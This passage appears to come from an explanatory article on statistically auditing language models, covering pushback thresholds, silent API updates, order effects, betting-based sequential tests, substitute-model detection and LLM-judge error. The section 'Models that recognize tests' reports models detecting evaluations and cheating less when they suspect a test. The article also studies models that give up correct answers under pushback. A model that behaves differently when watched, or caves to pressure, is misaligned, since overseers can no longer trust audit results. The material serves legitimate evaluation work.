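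The choice of method also has to depend on what the scan finds. All the Bayesian methods that Chopin and colleagues tested began with 12 trials at fixed disparities from 2,500 down to 20 arcseconds. The versions that assumed a steady rise had answers from most of the range but still gave wrong estimates, because none of their curves could fit those answers.

Another option is to start several staircases at different levels. In the made-up model, one that starts at two rounds will probably settle between three and four, and one that starts at nine will probably end up at ten. Running both takes about twice as many queries as one search, and the auditor can tell from the disagreement that something is wrong, but not what. Staircases can also end up far apart if a model gives way half the time at every level, because they then wander at random. Even if all the staircases agree, there may be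 a second region of failure that none of them passed through.

A method that allows for a peak is the least demanding remedy when the auditor can run about 120 queries. Psi-marginal is a good choice because it can treat the decline as a nuisance parameter and use its queries to estimate the threshold. It still relies on a formula, and the one Chopin and colleagues used has only one peak. A Gaussian process can follow several peaks and dips without a formula, but it smooths over narrow ones unless some queries are close to them. With 60 queries or fewer, the auditor should also check that the model's answers depend on the level at all, since flexible methods sometimes find a threshold in random answers.

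These remedies all pool the answers to different items into one curve, so they can't show differences between items at the same level. On some scales, the auditor can keep the item fixed and change only the level, as in the pushback audit, where the same question can have one objection or eight. Running a separate 30-query search on each of ten questions takes 300 queries and shows whether the questions share a threshold. This is impossible on a scale of human difficulty, because the difficulty of a given word, such as "loll", is fixed. The auditor then has to run each item several times, as with METR's tasks, to find out whether the model fails sometimes on every item, or always on some and never on others.

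## Does the same query keep the same response probabilities?

Adaptive methods treat all the answers in an audit as evidence about the same model. This requires *stationarity*, the assumption that a query has the same response probabilities throughout the audit. A stationary model can still be random. If it gives up its answer in 30% of six-round conversations on both Monday and Friday, it is stationary, even though nobody can predict the outcome of a single conversation. A deterministic model always returns the same reply to the same prompt, but if its provider replaces it with a different deterministic model on Wednesday, the auditor's results aren't stationary.

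Most of the methods also assume *independence*, which means that at a given level, earlier results don't affect the probability of the next one. Suppose a system with memory repeats its previous decision 80% of the time and, over a long audit, gives way in half of the conversations. The rate is stationary because it stays the same from week to week, but the decisions aren't independent. They come in runs, so 100 of them measure the rate only as precisely as 25 independent ones would.

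### How old answers outweigh new ones

Suppose an auditor has narrowed a model's threshold down to either 4 or 8 rounds of pushback, and answers are wrong 5% of the time. In a six-round conversation, the model holds out with a probability of 95% if its threshold is 8 and 5% if it is 4. Each time it holds out, the odds in favor of 8 go up by a factor of

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 19.$$

After ten such answers, the odds are $19^{10}$, or about six trillion to one. The provider then updates the model, and the threshold drops to 4. The model now gives way in each conversation, and each time the odds fall by a factor of 19. After five of these answers, the odds are still 2.5 million to one in favor of the old threshold. An auditor who stopped there would report a threshold of 8 with near certainty, although the last five answers all contradict it.

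The auditor needs ten opposite answers to cancel the ten old ones and bring the odds back to even. This takes about 11 queries on average, because 5% of the new answers are wrong too. If the auditor had made 30 queries before the update, getting back to even odds would take about 33 more.

A staircase with one-round steps would move from eight rounds down to four in four or five conversations, because it doesn't use the old answers. Bayesian methods need fewer queries when the model stays the same, but they recover more slowly when it changes.

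### Extra variation in human observers

Psychologists have long dealt with changing response probabilities, because people get tired, lose concentration and improve with practice. People's answers also depend on the ones they have just given. *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* (Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues, 2016) calls it an idealization to assume that answers are independent and have a fixed probability. When that assumption fails, the results usually vary more than the binomial formula predicts, so error bars based on that formula are too narrow.

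Their solution is to let the probability itself vary. Trials at the same level form a block, and each block gets its own probability, drawn from a beta distribution with mean $P$ and variance $\eta^2 P(1-P)$. The new parameter $\eta$ runs from 0 to 1. The observed proportion in a block of $n$ trials then has variance

$$\left(\eta^2 + \frac{1-\eta^2}{n}\right)P(1-P).$$

With $\eta = 0$ this is the ordinary binomial variance. With $\eta = 0.2$ and $P = 0.5$, 20 conversations give a standard error of 15 percentage points instead of the binomial 11, and 200 conversations give 11 points instead of 3.5. At these values, the standard error can't fall below 10 points however large the block is, because extra conversations only make the estimate of that block's own probability more precise.

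A program can estimate $\eta$ together with the threshold, slope, guess rate and lapse rate. Schütt and colleagues did this for 489 data sets from experiments on seeing contrast. The estimate of $\eta$ was practically zero in 293 of them, around 0.2 in a few, and never above 0.35. They also simulated observers whose threshold drifted by up to about 40% in either direction or depended on the previous trial. The threshold estimates were unbiased, and the 95% intervals contained the true threshold between 75% and 98% of the time, with the drifting observers at the lower end. Intervals from the binomial formula were worse, and worsened with more trials.

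This approach can miss a steady trend. If an observer improves during the experiment and the researcher pools early and late trials at each level, the averages may fit a smooth curve perfectly, leaving $\eta$ near zero. Adaptive methods also often make only one query at a level, and a block of one trial contains no information about extra variation. Schütt and colleagues suggest making adaptive methods choose from a smaller set of levels. A pushback audit with eight possible lengths already does this, but an auditor who varies prompt length would have to pick perhaps ten lengths and return to them.

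A language model with fixed weights doesn't get tired or learn between separate queries, so its responses might show less extra variation. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) counted the brands that models recommended when they answered the same question repeatedly. The counts for a single question varied no more than expected by chance, but counts pooled across different questions varied more than that. This evidence is weak because he is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on his protocol, and he had to correct an earlier version of the paper that included results from synthetic data. It still suggests that auditors should treat the question as a possible source of extra variation, even when the model doesn't change.

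### Silent updates

Auditors usually reach a model through an *endpoint*, an address to which they send requests. The provider may change the model or the software that runs it without renaming the endpoint. To find out how often this happens, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months.

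They requested a one-token reply and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared the averages from 24 requests with those from the next 24. They counted a change only if the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its usual size for that endpoint. In tests on small open models, the same kind of comparison could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 or $332 for two methods that use only the text of the replies.

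The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at this rate, the chance of at least one during an audit is about 0.2% for one day, 1.6% for a week and 7% for 30 days. Rates ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, but the OpenAI data cover 6.9 endpoint-years, so the true rate there could plausibly be as high as about 0.4 a year. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable because the weights are public.

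Nobody knows how many of these 37 were real updates to a model. When the researchers asked some of the providers, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. The strict criteria would also miss small changes and changes spread over weeks. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities.

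A change in the reply to "x" also doesn't mean the model's response to pushback has changed. The study estimates how often stationarity fails somewhere, but not how far thresholds move when it does.

### Queries on the border between two answers

Most endpoints return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that uses *border inputs*, prompts for which the model's two most likely tokens have almost equal probabilities.

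A language model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens matter and the first is ahead by $d$, its probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}},$$

where $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose an update raises $d$ by 0.02. The probability of the first token changes as follows:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.01 |
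|---|---|---|
| Tokens tied before the update | 50% → 50.5% | 50% → 88% |
| First token ahead by 1 | 73.1% → 73.5% | 100% → 100% |

At a low temperature, the tied prompt magnifies a tiny change and the other prompt hides it. The information that one reply gives about $d$ is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{T^2},$$

the formula for a test item with discrimination $1/T$. For tied tokens this is $1/(4T^2)$, which grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero. If one token is ahead, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $T^2$, and the information goes to zero.

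Exact ties should almost never happen, but limited numerical precision and small server fluctuations make them common enough to find. The researchers sent random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that got more than one answer. They found at least one of these border inputs on up to 78% of 131 endpoints. After even a small update, a border input usually starts getting the same answer every time, so they checked for changes by comparing a few new replies to each prompt with 50 earlier ones.

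In a separate trial, set up before that search, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One coincided with a public announcement by Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year across the trial, and the true rate may be higher because the method couldn't confirm changes in the first or last four days. At 2.4 a year, a 30-day audit has an 18% chance of encountering a change. This rate isn't directly comparable to the earlier 0.86, because the researchers mostly chose cheap endpoints and used a different detector.

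Queries near a behavioral threshold are sensitive to updates for a similar reason. In the made-up model from the earlier sections, suppose an update raises $a$ from 4 rounds to 4.5. The probability of giving way falls by 10 percentage points at four rounds, but by only 1.5 at one round and 1.0 at eight. Adaptive methods put most of their queries near the threshold, where such an update changes the answers most. The update therefore distorts their estimate of the psychometric function more, but the auditor is also more likely to notice it. The effect is much weaker than for border inputs at low temperature, because the probability changes gradually near the threshold instead of switching abruptly when a near-tie is broken.

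### Server load and routing

An endpoint's behavior can vary without any update. Servers process requests together in a *batch*, whose size depends on how many people are using the system. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding can depend on the batch size. Successive requests may also go to different types of chip. As a result, a model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Chauvin and colleagues cite Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), who traced these differences to batch size and proposed software that removes the effect.

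If the load varies at random, batching adds a little randomness to each query but doesn't bias the threshold estimate. GPT-4.1's log probabilities for "x" fluctuated around a steady average for two weeks. Bias arises when load and level vary together, for example when an auditor runs all the short conversations in the morning and all the long ones at the busiest time of day. In a fixed design, running the levels in random order prevents this. With an adaptive method, the auditor can repeat some earlier levels at another time of day.

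Batching can have a sizable effect. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) found that with one version of the software, an open model generated the expected replies when it processed one request at a time but distorted ones in larger batches. Kang repeated the six potentially affected checks one request at a time and reached the same conclusions. Neither Kang nor Chauvin and colleagues measured how far batching moves a behavioral threshold.

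Routing mistakes can have a larger effect than rounding. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's responses for weeks before anyone noticed, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point. If a model fails 10% of the time normally and 60% of the time on a misconfigured server, sending 16% of requests to that server raises the overall failure rate to 18%. An auditor would see the model become less reliable even though its weights hadn't changed.

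### When one answer affects the next

In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when the interviewer asked about him before Al Gore, and 57% did when the interviewer asked about him after Gore. For Gore, the figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. Kang gave similar pairs of questions to the small open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to see whether the order also affected its answers.

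He tested 18 pairs of questions, and each question had two possible answers. For each pair, he asked the model the first question, recorded the probabilities of its two answers, added one of those answers to the conversation, and asked the second question. He did this for both possible first answers and with the questions in both orders. In 12 of the 18 pairs, at least one question's answer probabilities changed by more than 30 percentage points when it came second instead of first. The largest change was 99 points.

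The answers were also nearly deterministic. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 99% at more than half of the points that Kang measured. When he told the model to answer as a survey respondent, seven of the eight pairs he tested were still nearly deterministic. In 8 of the 13 pairs with answers labeled A and B, swapping the labels changed at least one of Kang's two measures of order effects by more than 0.3.

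Repeating a query measures only the randomness that remains when everything in the prompt stays the same. An auditor could get the same answer from such a model 20 times in a row, yet all 20 answers could flip if an unrelated question came first. This evidence comes from one small model giving single-token answers without reasoning, so the size of these effects may not carry over to larger models or longer replies. The effects are still a good reason to start each query in a fresh session, where the model sees nothing from earlier queries.

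In the pushback audit, running a fresh session for each conversation length from one to eight rounds takes 44 replies from the model. A single eight-round conversation takes nine, and the judge can score the answer after every round. But these eight scores aren't independent, because a model that gives up its answer in round three will often stick to the new one in round four. The auditor can still use the conversation by recording only the first round in which the model gives up its answer, as in *Time-To-Inconsistency*. Twenty such conversations then count as 20 observations rather than 160.

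### Models that recognize tests

Starting a fresh session doesn't stop a prompt from looking like a test, and models are getting better at recognizing tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. An auditor can look for such remarks, but they may become a less reliable guide. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an article by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on its tests of models before release, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

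Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic looked for such an effect in Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal states, and found that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model's recognition of a test was connected to a concrete choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. However, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company says little or nothing about how the model's behavior changed, or by how much.

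A small experiment suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one of the most obvious cues, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

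If a model recognizes tests equally often throughout the audit, this doesn't violate stationarity. The auditor then gets a consistent estimate of how the model behaves when it suspects a test, which may differ from how it behaves with ordinary users. More queries of the same kind won't correct this difference.

A different problem arises when a model recognizes tests more often as the level increases. Suppose it cheats in 34% of the tasks it thinks are real and 7% of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 20% of short tasks and 90% of long ones, its cheating rate falls from about 29% to 10% as the tasks get longer, even if length has no other effect. The probability of cheating at each length stays the same from query to query, but the auditor would wrongly conclude that long tasks make the model more honest.

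Adaptive searches raise a further possibility, since they tend to send many nearly identical queries. In fresh sessions, a model without memory can't notice this. In a single long conversation, or in a product that remembers past conversations, the repetition could reveal the test. This can even happen within one query. Eight identical objections look more like an experiment than one objection does, so a long pushback conversation may be easier to recognize than a short one. (The provider can see all the queries, whatever the model sees, and the risk that it manipulates its answers came up earlier.)

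The result from peralice doesn't show whether repetition has this effect, because the experiment changed a line in the prompt, not the number of similar queries before it. An auditor could test this by placing zero, five or 20 similar exchanges before the same final query and comparing the failure rates. About 30 runs per condition would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as 34% versus 7%, but smaller differences would need many more. A difference could also come from carry-over of the kind Kang found, so the auditor should include a condition with the same number of unrelated exchanges.

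### Protecting a search from change

Starting a fresh session for each query is the simplest precaution and is usually worth the overhead. It removes carry-over between queries in any system without memory, but it doesn't address silent updates, server load or prompts that look artificial.

To detect changes, an auditor can repeat a *reference query*, whose wording and level stay fixed, throughout the audit. The result of a conversation near the threshold is sensitive to change, but it is also random, so a single result provides little evidence. In the made-up model, an auditor needs about 90 four-round conversations before the change and another 90 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of one round. This is several times as many queries as the threshold search itself needs.

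Checking with border inputs takes far fewer queries. With the settings Chauvin and colleagues used, each check takes 15 very short queries, three for each of five prompts, once the auditor has collected the initial replies. The auditor has to find new border inputs for each model, because one model's border inputs are no more likely than other prompts to work for another model. The check also fails on endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the auditor can't see the first token. If a check reveals a change, the auditor still has to find out whether the threshold moved, for example by running the search again using only the new answers. Repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm, so a single unusual result is a reason to check again before discarding anything.

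Discounting old answers doesn't require detecting a change. Before each update, the program raises every probability in the posterior to a power $\lambda$ slightly below 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1. An answer from $k$ queries ago then counts $\lambda^k$ as much as a new one. With $\lambda = 0.9$ in the example at the start of this section, five opposite answers outweigh the ten old ones, whereas it would take more than ten without discounting.

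Giving older answers less weight permanently limits precision. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the estimate never becomes more precise than one from 19 equally weighted answers, even after a thousand queries. In the made-up model, this means a standard error of at least half a round. With $\lambda = 0.98$, the limit is 99 answers, but the estimate recovers more slowly from a change.

Discounting is a poor choice for an audit that takes a day. At the rates in the two monitoring studies, the chance of an update during the audit is below 1%, so it makes more sense to keep all the answers at full weight and check a few border inputs at the beginning and end. Discounting is more useful to someone who tracks the same product for months and expects its threshold to drift, because that auditor needs the current threshold more than an average over the past year.

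## Drawing conclusions from queries chosen adaptively

### Failure rates that reflect the search

In the staircase example earlier, the model gave way in seven of eleven pushback conversations, but we can learn almost nothing about the model from that 64% failure rate. With one-round steps, failures minus successes equals the number of rounds the staircase has moved down, which here is three, from seven to four. A long staircase settles near the model's 50% threshold, and from then on failures and successes roughly balance. Its overall failure rate is therefore about half whether the threshold is two rounds or 20, as long as it is on the scale.

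A search that aims at failures, such as ProEval's, raises the rate instead. Neither rate describes ordinary use. Suppose 90% of users who object to an answer do so once and 10% do so twice. The made-up model from the earlier sections then gives way in just under 10% of these conversations. An auditor who knows how often users object can calculate this from the fitted curve. But an adaptive search makes few queries at one or two rounds, so the result depends heavily on the assumed formula. Estimating the rate from a separate random sample of ordinary conversations is safer.

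### Slopes that come out too steep

Choosing levels adaptively distorts the fitted curve less than the raw rate. The probability of a whole set of answers is the product, over all queries, of the chance that the auditor picks the level given the earlier answers and the chance of the answer at that level. Only the chances of the answers depend on the model's threshold and slope, so the auditor can fit the curve as if the levels had been fixed in advance. *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs* (Kristensen, Bødkergaard and Bibby, 2022) shows that the estimates still approach the true values as the number of trials grows. With few trials, however, they can be biased.

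Let $T_x$ be the number of queries at level $x$ and $\hat p_x$ the failure rate observed there. Then

$$\text{bias}(\hat p_x) = -\frac{\text{Cov}(T_x, \hat p_x)}{\mathbb{E}[T_x]}.$$

In a fixed design $T_x$ never varies, so the covariance and the bias are zero. For an adaptive case, take a level at which the model fails half the time. The auditor queries it once, leaves for good after a failure, and repeats the query once after a success. Half the time, the observed failure rate is 100%, from a single query. Otherwise it is 50% or 0%, with equal probability, from two. The average is

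$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.625,$$

which is 12.5 percentage points too high. The formula gives the same result, since the covariance is −0.1875 and the auditor makes 1.5 queries on average.

Something similar happens at the ends of a staircase. If a few chance failures make long conversations look worse than they are, the staircase moves to shorter ones and rarely returns to correct the estimate. At the short end, a chance run of successes moves the staircase to longer conversations and leaves the estimated failure rate too low. The curve then looks too steep because its top is too high and its bottom too low. Kristensen and colleagues offer this only as an intuition, because the formula applies to separate failure rates and not to the slope of a fitted curve.

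Their simulations agree with it. They gave 25 to 100 simulated subjects 25 to 100 trials each, with levels chosen by a staircase or at random. The staircase overestimated the slope more than random levels did and had larger slope errors overall, but it estimated the 50% threshold about as well or better. The slope bias shrank with more trials. Even the smallest simulation pooled 625 trials, though, so the bias could be larger in an audit of one model with 100 queries.

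Overestimating the slope does the most harm when the auditor uses the curve to find a level other than the 50% threshold. In the made-up model, the failure rate reaches 15% at about 2.0 rounds. If the auditor estimates the slope $b$ as 1.3 instead of 1 and gets everything else right, the curve puts that point at 2.45 rounds, where the model actually fails 20% of the time.

### Stopping when the result looks significant

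An auditor who sees the answers as they arrive can also choose when to stop. Suppose a provider claims that its model gives way in at most 20% of four-round conversations. The auditor tests this claim after every ten conversations and plans to stop as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level.

An ordinary significance test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the auditor looks once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. The observed failure rate fluctuates by chance, and each extra look is another opportunity to test it when it happens to be high. For roughly normal data and equally spaced looks, the false-alarm rate is about 8% with two looks and 19% with ten. The false-alarm rate approaches 100% if the auditor keeps looking indefinitely. In *Betting against the simulator*, Bortolato (2026) recomputed ordinary tests every ten steps in two simulations of 400 and 500 steps, and the tests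 rejected a true hypothesis in 39% and 32% of runs.

### Tests by betting

A test by betting lets the auditor look after every answer. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the provider's claim. Before each conversation, the auditor names an alternative failure rate, say 50%. Wealth is then multiplied by the probability of the answer under the alternative, divided by its probability under the claim. A failure multiplies it by $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ and a success by $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. (Abraham Wald built a sequential test on the same ratio in 1945.) Three bets might go like this:

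| Bet | The model | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gives way | 2.5 | 2.50 |
| 2 | holds out | 0.625 | 1.56 |
| 3 | gives way | 2.5 | 3.91 |

If the failure rate is exactly 20%, the average multiplier is $0.2 \times 2.5 + 0.8 \times 0.625 = 1$, and if the rate is lower, the average is below 1. So while the claim is true, no bet increases the auditor's wealth on average. The chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20 is therefore at most one in 20, because otherwise a gambler who stopped at 20 would have an average wealth above 1. This means the auditor can reject the claim as soon as wealth reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Two more failures after the third bet would bring wealth to 24.4, enough to reject after five conversations. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the required wealth is $1/\alpha$.

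The freedom to stop at any time weakens the evidence an auditor gets from the same results. If the auditor had planned exactly five conversations, four or more failures would have a probability of only 0.7% under the claim, whereas a wealth of 24.4 limits the false-alarm probability only to 4.1%.

A poorly chosen bet can also lose money against a false claim. If the true failure rate is 50%, betting on 50% reaches a wealth of 20 after about 13 conversations. If the true rate is 30%, the claim is still false, but the same bet loses about 5% of its wealth per conversation in the long run. Betting on 30% would reach 20, but only after about 106 conversations. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of placing such bets. The best results came from estimating the alternative from earlier answers and spreading the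 initial wealth over bets that start at different times, since an auditor may need a while to find where the model is weak.

Betting suits adaptive audits because each bet only has to be fair given everything that happened before it, so the auditor can use earlier answers to choose both the next query and the next bet. But the claim being tested must cover all the queries, for example "the failure rate is at most 20% at every length up to four rounds". Rejecting this claim shows that the failure rate is above 20% at some length, but not necessarily which one.

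Zhou and colleagues tried this on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Their adaptive auditor learned to pick notes and questions from the weak categories without being told what the categories were. In separate tests with a simulated weakness in chemistry, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 answers. Auditors who sampled evenly across subjects, or followed a plan made in advance, often passed models that had the weakness, so the strength of the evidence from a passed audit depends on how the auditor searched.

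### A test for changed behavior

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used betting to check whether a model still behaves like an earlier version. The auditor sends the same prompt to both versions, and a program scores each reply from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network $\phi$, trained on the scores so far, places the next bet:

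$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi(\text{old score}) - \phi(\text{new score})}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

If the network gives the old version's score a value of 0.3 and the new version's −0.1, wealth grows by a factor of 1.4 when $\varepsilon = 0$. If the versions behave alike, the two values are equal on average. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the amount of change the auditor will accept, and it reduces wealth at every bet. Changing only the sampling settings made a difference of 0.0038 to Llama 3's toxicity scores, and a tolerance of that size reduces wealth by about 0.4% per bet.

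The researchers removed the safety training from three open models and saved ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it detected bigger changes sooner. When they compared a model with itself, the test raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time. In a translation experiment, they set the tolerance to the difference that better prompting made to Llama 3. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from the multilingual model Aya 23 in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples.

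The test can miss a change that affects very few prompts, such as a backdoor that responds to one phrase. It also took prompts from a fixed stream, and Richter and colleagues left choosing the most informative prompts for future work.

### Choosing prompts that expose a substitute

Bortolato chose prompts adaptively for a closely related problem, in which a provider advertises one model but answers some queries with a cheaper one. The auditor sees only the replies and has a local copy of the advertised model. Unlike the methods for detecting silent updates, this method needs neither log probabilities nor earlier replies from the endpoint.

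The advertised model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, stored with 8 bits per weight. The substitutes were the same model stored with 4 or 3 bits per weight, and another model a third of its size. The replies came from real models, but Bortolato simulated which queries the provider redirected to a substitute. Four prompts asked for random output: eight digits, a number from 1 to 100, a color, and six coin flips. Any color is an acceptable answer, but a substitute may favor different colors than the advertised model does.

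For each query, the auditor also generates eight replies to the same prompt with the local copy. A scoring rule, fixed before the new reply arrives, gives each of the nine replies a weight, with higher weights for those that look more like the provider's. Wealth is multiplied by

$$\frac{9 \times \text{weight of the provider's reply}}{\text{total weight of all nine}}.$$

If the provider's reply has a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 1 each, the multiplier is $18/10 = 1.8$. If the provider's reply has a weight of 0.5 instead, the multiplier is 0.53. When the provider is honest, its reply comes from the same model as the others, so the multiplier averages 1 even if the scoring rule is poor.

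The auditor calculates each prompt's average gain in log wealth per query and adds a bonus that shrinks as the prompt is used. It sends the prompt with the highest total next, but gives every prompt at least a tenth of the queries. The auditor came to ask for a color more often because the substitutes differed most on that prompt.

This took 8 to 61% fewer queries than picking prompts uniformly at random. The 61% reduction came from a scoring rule trained beforehand on replies from a substitute, in the scenario where the median fell from 59 queries to 23. The three rules that learned during the audit reduced queries by between 8% and just under half.

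How soon those three rules detected a substitute depended on what the provider did:

- When it redirected some of the queries to one of the cheaper models, the median was 36 to 218 queries, and at least 92% of runs detected the substitute within 400.
- When it answered every query with a "sharpened" version of the advertised model, which gives common replies more often, every run detected it, after a median of 78 to 130 queries. The most common color went from 23% to 44% of replies.

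The two rules trained beforehand never detected the sharpened model, because it resembled the advertised model more than the substitute they were trained to detect. When the substitute was a cheaper model, one of them was the fastest rule, needing 23 to 50 queries. An auditor who can't guess what the provider might do is better off with a rule that learns during the audit, or with an average of the two kinds of rule, which was nearly as fast as the better one in every scenario.

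At most 5.3% of runs raised a false alarm when the local copy answered the same prompt as the provider, but every run did when the local copy answered a random prompt instead. Outsiders can't use the method on closed models, because they don't have the weights to run a local copy. An alarm also shows only that the replies come from a different distribution, which doesn't mean the model has become easier to sway.

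### When the judge makes mistakes

All these methods take the scored answers at face value. Let $s$ be the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real failures it labels as failures, and $c$ its *specificity*, the share of acceptable answers it labels as acceptable. The formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to correct answers works for failures too:

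$$\text{reported failure rate} = s\,P(x) + (1-c)\,(1-P(x))$$

In the made-up model, the failure rate really reaches 50% at 4.1 rounds of pushback. Different judges would put that point elsewhere:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate reaches 50% at |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4.1 rounds |
| 80% | 95% | 4.6 rounds |
| 60% | 95% | 6.2 rounds |
| 50% | 95% | never |
| 95% | 70% | 3.2 rounds |

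A judge that overlooks concessions makes the model look tougher, and one that sees concessions everywhere makes it look weaker. With the 80% judge, a reported rate of 50% means that the true rate is

$$P = \frac{0.50 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.60.$$

If the judge's error rates are the same at every level, an auditor can also avoid this error without knowing those rates. The reported curve is then still a psychometric function with the original midpoint $a$ and steepness $b$, and only its guess and lapse rates differ. The auditor can estimate the guess and lapse rates along with $a$, and report $a$ as the threshold. In every row of the table, $a$ is 4 rounds. This method fails if longer conversations are harder to judge, which seems likely when the concession is a small part of a long transcript.

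To measure sensitivity and specificity, people must label some of the answers. With 15 labeled failures, an estimated sensitivity of 80% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The estimated threshold would be 5.1 rounds using a judge with 70% sensitivity and 4.3 using one with 90%, so a small set of labels leaves a lot of uncertainty. In one example, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labels to narrow the 95% interval for an accuracy to ten points, even with unlimited answers scored by a judge.

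Labels for one model's answers may not be valid for correcting a judge's verdicts on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) summarizes a judge by $J = s + c - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. The correction formula divides by $J$, so a low $J$ magnifies small errors in the labels. Fiedler also found that using the same correction for both models can make the better one look worse, with a confidence interval that appears to rule out the truth. Anyone comparing two models' thresholds should therefore label answers from each, including some near the threshold, where half-concessions are probably most common.

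### An audit with 200 queries

Suppose an auditor has 200 queries for the pushback test and wants the threshold, some protection against surprises, and a rough failure rate for ordinary use. One possible split is:

| Part | Queries |
|---|---|
| Coarse scan, five conversations at each length from one to eight rounds | 40 |
| Adaptive search for the threshold | 120 |
| The same four-round conversation, repeated throughout the audit | 20 |
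| Conversations drawn at random from ordinary use | 20 |

These numbers are only an example. An auditor who has tested many similar models could shrink the scan, and one who cares mostly about ordinary users should move queries from the search to the random sample.

In the scan, five queries at a level with a 30% failure rate produce at least one failure 83% of the time, since $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$. Five queries are too few to estimate the rate well, because one failure in five is compatible with rates from about 1% to 72%. If the failure rate appears to drop sharply at longer lengths, the auditor should continue with a method that allows for a peak.

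Otherwise, a version of the Psi method can choose the next 120 queries. With those queries and the scan, the auditor could estimate the made-up model's midpoint with a standard error of about 0.2 rounds at best. The real error will be larger, because the auditor also has to estimate the slope and the guess and lapse rates.

The repeated conversations are only good for detecting large changes. If the model fails in five of the first ten and none of the last ten, something has probably changed, but a drop from five failures to one could easily be chance. An auditor worried about smaller changes should add inputs near the failure boundary.

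The auditor must choose the random conversations before the audit starts, so that earlier results can't influence the selection. If none of the 20 fails, the 95% upper bound on the ordinary failure rate is about 14%, because $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. This is weak reassurance, since a model that fails in 10% of ordinary conversations has a 12% chance of passing all 20.

The auditor can also bet against the provider's claims during the search, which takes no extra queries when the search is already making suitable ones. The made-up model gives way in 47.5% of four-round conversations, so a well-chosen bet would refute a claimed limit of 20% after about 16 of them. At three rounds, the true rate is 28%, so the same claim would also be false, but refuting it would take about 170 conversations, more than the search has. The auditor should then report the result as "inconclusive". *BARS* (Liu,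 Li and colleagues, 2026) allows for such an outcome in a related task, finding a model's most common answer by repeated sampling. Its program can report that the budget is too small instead of forcing an answer. An auditor who tests several claims also needs a higher threshold for rejecting each one. With ten claims, requiring a wealth of 200 keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below 5%.

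For others to check the conclusions, the audit should report:

- the model and endpoint, the dates, the sampling settings, and the exact wording of the questions and objections
- the rules for choosing levels and for stopping, any prior or formula for the curve, and which of these the auditor changed along the way
- every query and scored answer in order, including any the auditor discarded and why
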